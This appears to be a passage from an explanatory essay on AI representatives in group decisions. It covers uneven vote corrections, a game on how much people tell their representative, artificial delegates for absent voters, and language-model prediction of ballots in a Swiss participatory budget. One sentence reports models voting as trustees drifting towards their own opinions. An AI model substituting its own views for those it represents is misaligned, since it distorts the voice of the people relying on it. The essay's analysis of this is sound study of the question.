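Even honest corrections can distort the result if one side's supporters make more of them. Suppose the representatives of the cooperative's 1,000 members make random errors on 10% of the votes on each side. They misrecord 52 of B's 520 supporters and 48 of A's 480, and B leads by 516 to 484. Now suppose that most of A's supporters are retired and correct 38 of the 48 errors on their side, while B's supporters mostly work evenings and correct only 5 of their 52. A then wins by 517 to 483.

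Every correction was accurate, and the representatives treated both sides alike. The winners prevailed because they had more time to make corrections. Making corrections easier would help only if it also reached the people who never open the app.

Blind random checks would catch some of these errors. Suppose the platform asks 100 people recorded for A and 100 recorded for B which option they support. If the only errors were the 52 votes wrongly moved from B to A, it should find about ten mistakes in the first group and none in the second. Ten mistakes in 100 would suggest about 53 wrong votes among the 532 for A, and 33 are enough to change the winner. The sample is too small to declare B the winner, but the result would justify asking all 1,000 members to confirm their votes.

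### How much people tell their representatives

People also choose how much effort to make before the vote. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this choice as a game between two people. Each has a preferred outcome and decides what share of it to reveal to their representative. Whatever they leave out, the representative fills in with the model's default. The group's decision is the average of what the two representatives say, and each person's loss is

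loss = (preferred outcome − group decision)² + cost of revealing

The cost rises with every further detail and becomes infinite for full disclosure, so nobody ever reveals everything.

The results depend on whether the two people agree. Say that the model's default is a rent rise of £50 a month. In the simplest version of the game, with distances measured in steps of £10 and the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, two invented cases work out like this:

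| What the two people want | Share that each reveals | Group decision |
|---|---|---|
| £20 and £80 | 89% | £50 |
| £20 and £20 | 67% | £30 |

The two people who disagree reveal a lot because each has to counter the other, and they get the same result as if they had spoken for themselves. The two who agree each rely on the other to do the explaining, so they get £30 even though both want £20.

Chen and colleagues study only two people, but the same calculation gives a worse result for a larger group. If nine households all want £20, each reveals 29% and the decision is about £41. With 18 or more, nobody finds it worthwhile to reveal anything, and the building gets the model's £50. A unanimous group could end up with an outcome none of its members wanted, even though each representative faithfully reported what it had been told.

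People whose views are already close to the default gain from this. Suppose that Ana wants £20 and her neighbour wants £40. He tells his representative nothing, Ana reveals 81% of her view, and the decision is about £38. If they had both spoken for themselves, it would have been £30. Ana ends up further from her goal even though she did all the explaining. Similarly, when models voted as trustees, their drift towards their own opinions had less effect on people who already shared those opinions.

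Using representatives can still be worthwhile. When both people want £20, representatives reduce the total loss if the burden of attending in person is more than about 2.1 for each person on the model's scale. Lowering the burden of revealing also helps. If it were a quarter as high, each person would reveal 83%, and the decision would be £25. A short, well-designed interview could therefore improve both the collective result and Ana's own representation.

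The model assumes that people know the default and each other's wishes, and that they care only about the outcome and their own effort. Real tenants may explain themselves because they enjoy it, or say nothing because they don't know the default. Nobody has yet tested the predictions on people. A platform could reduce the temptation to rely on others by publishing the model's default before the interviews, so that everyone could see the effect of saying nothing.

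### Representatives for people who don't vote

These errors have to be weighed against what happens without representatives, when absent people go uncounted. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 voters making 50 decisions in a row. For each decision, voters could approve as many of the five options as they liked. Fourteen voters belonged to a majority with similar tastes and six to a minority. Some of the voting rules gave extra weight to people who had often lost, so that the minority won now and then.

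Under such rules, a voter can gain weight just by being absent. Under Perpetual Consensus, for example, everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 in each round, and those who approved of the winner then lose some of their weight. A missing voter approves of nothing, so she loses none. After five missed meetings she returns with a weight of 6, while the average is still about 1, even if she would have been happy with all five decisions.

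Shah and colleagues gave absent voters artificial delegates that learn from each person's earlier votes. They measured how unequal people's influence was and how long anybody went without a decision they approved of. Under most voting rules, absence made both worse, and delegates brought both measures close to their levels at full attendance. The results stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than about half of the rounds, at which point the delegates had too few votes to learn from.

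The simulated conditions are favourable for a representative. The voters weigh the features of each option using a fixed formula with some random noise, and the delegates use a formula of the same form to predict their choices. Preferences never change, and everyone is equally likely to be absent. The delegates are simple statistical models with no default opinions, so the simulations leave out the shared errors that do the most damage.

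*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared language models' predictions with real votes, including those from a 2023 vote on how to spend part of the budget of Aarau, a Swiss town. The models predicted individual ballots badly when there were many projects to choose from. Their predicted ballots agreed with the real ones by about 6% in the actual Aarau vote, compared with 84.5% in American presidential elections with two candidates. The collective results matched much better, at around 70% under rules designed to represent voters in proportion to their numbers. Agreement was considerably lower under the usual rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

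Part of that stability comes from the rules. One of them, equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win no matter who votes. When 80% of the voters dropped out, 84% of the winners stayed the same. After correcting for the larger number of winners, Majumdar and colleagues found that the proportional rules still had an advantage, but a smaller one. But if representatives' mistakes barely change the result, people's corrections will barely change it either.

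Representatives were most useful for the people least likely to vote. Giving representatives to 94 of 126 people with little interest in politics recovered up to 50% more of the agreement lost through their absence than giving representatives to randomly chosen voters. People unlikely to vote differ from regular voters, so leaving them out changes which projects win. This is the best argument for giving Ana a representative even if it makes mistakes. But Ana works every evening the association meets, so she has no past votes for her representative to learn from. It would have to rely on her interview, and on the model's default wherever the interview has gaps.
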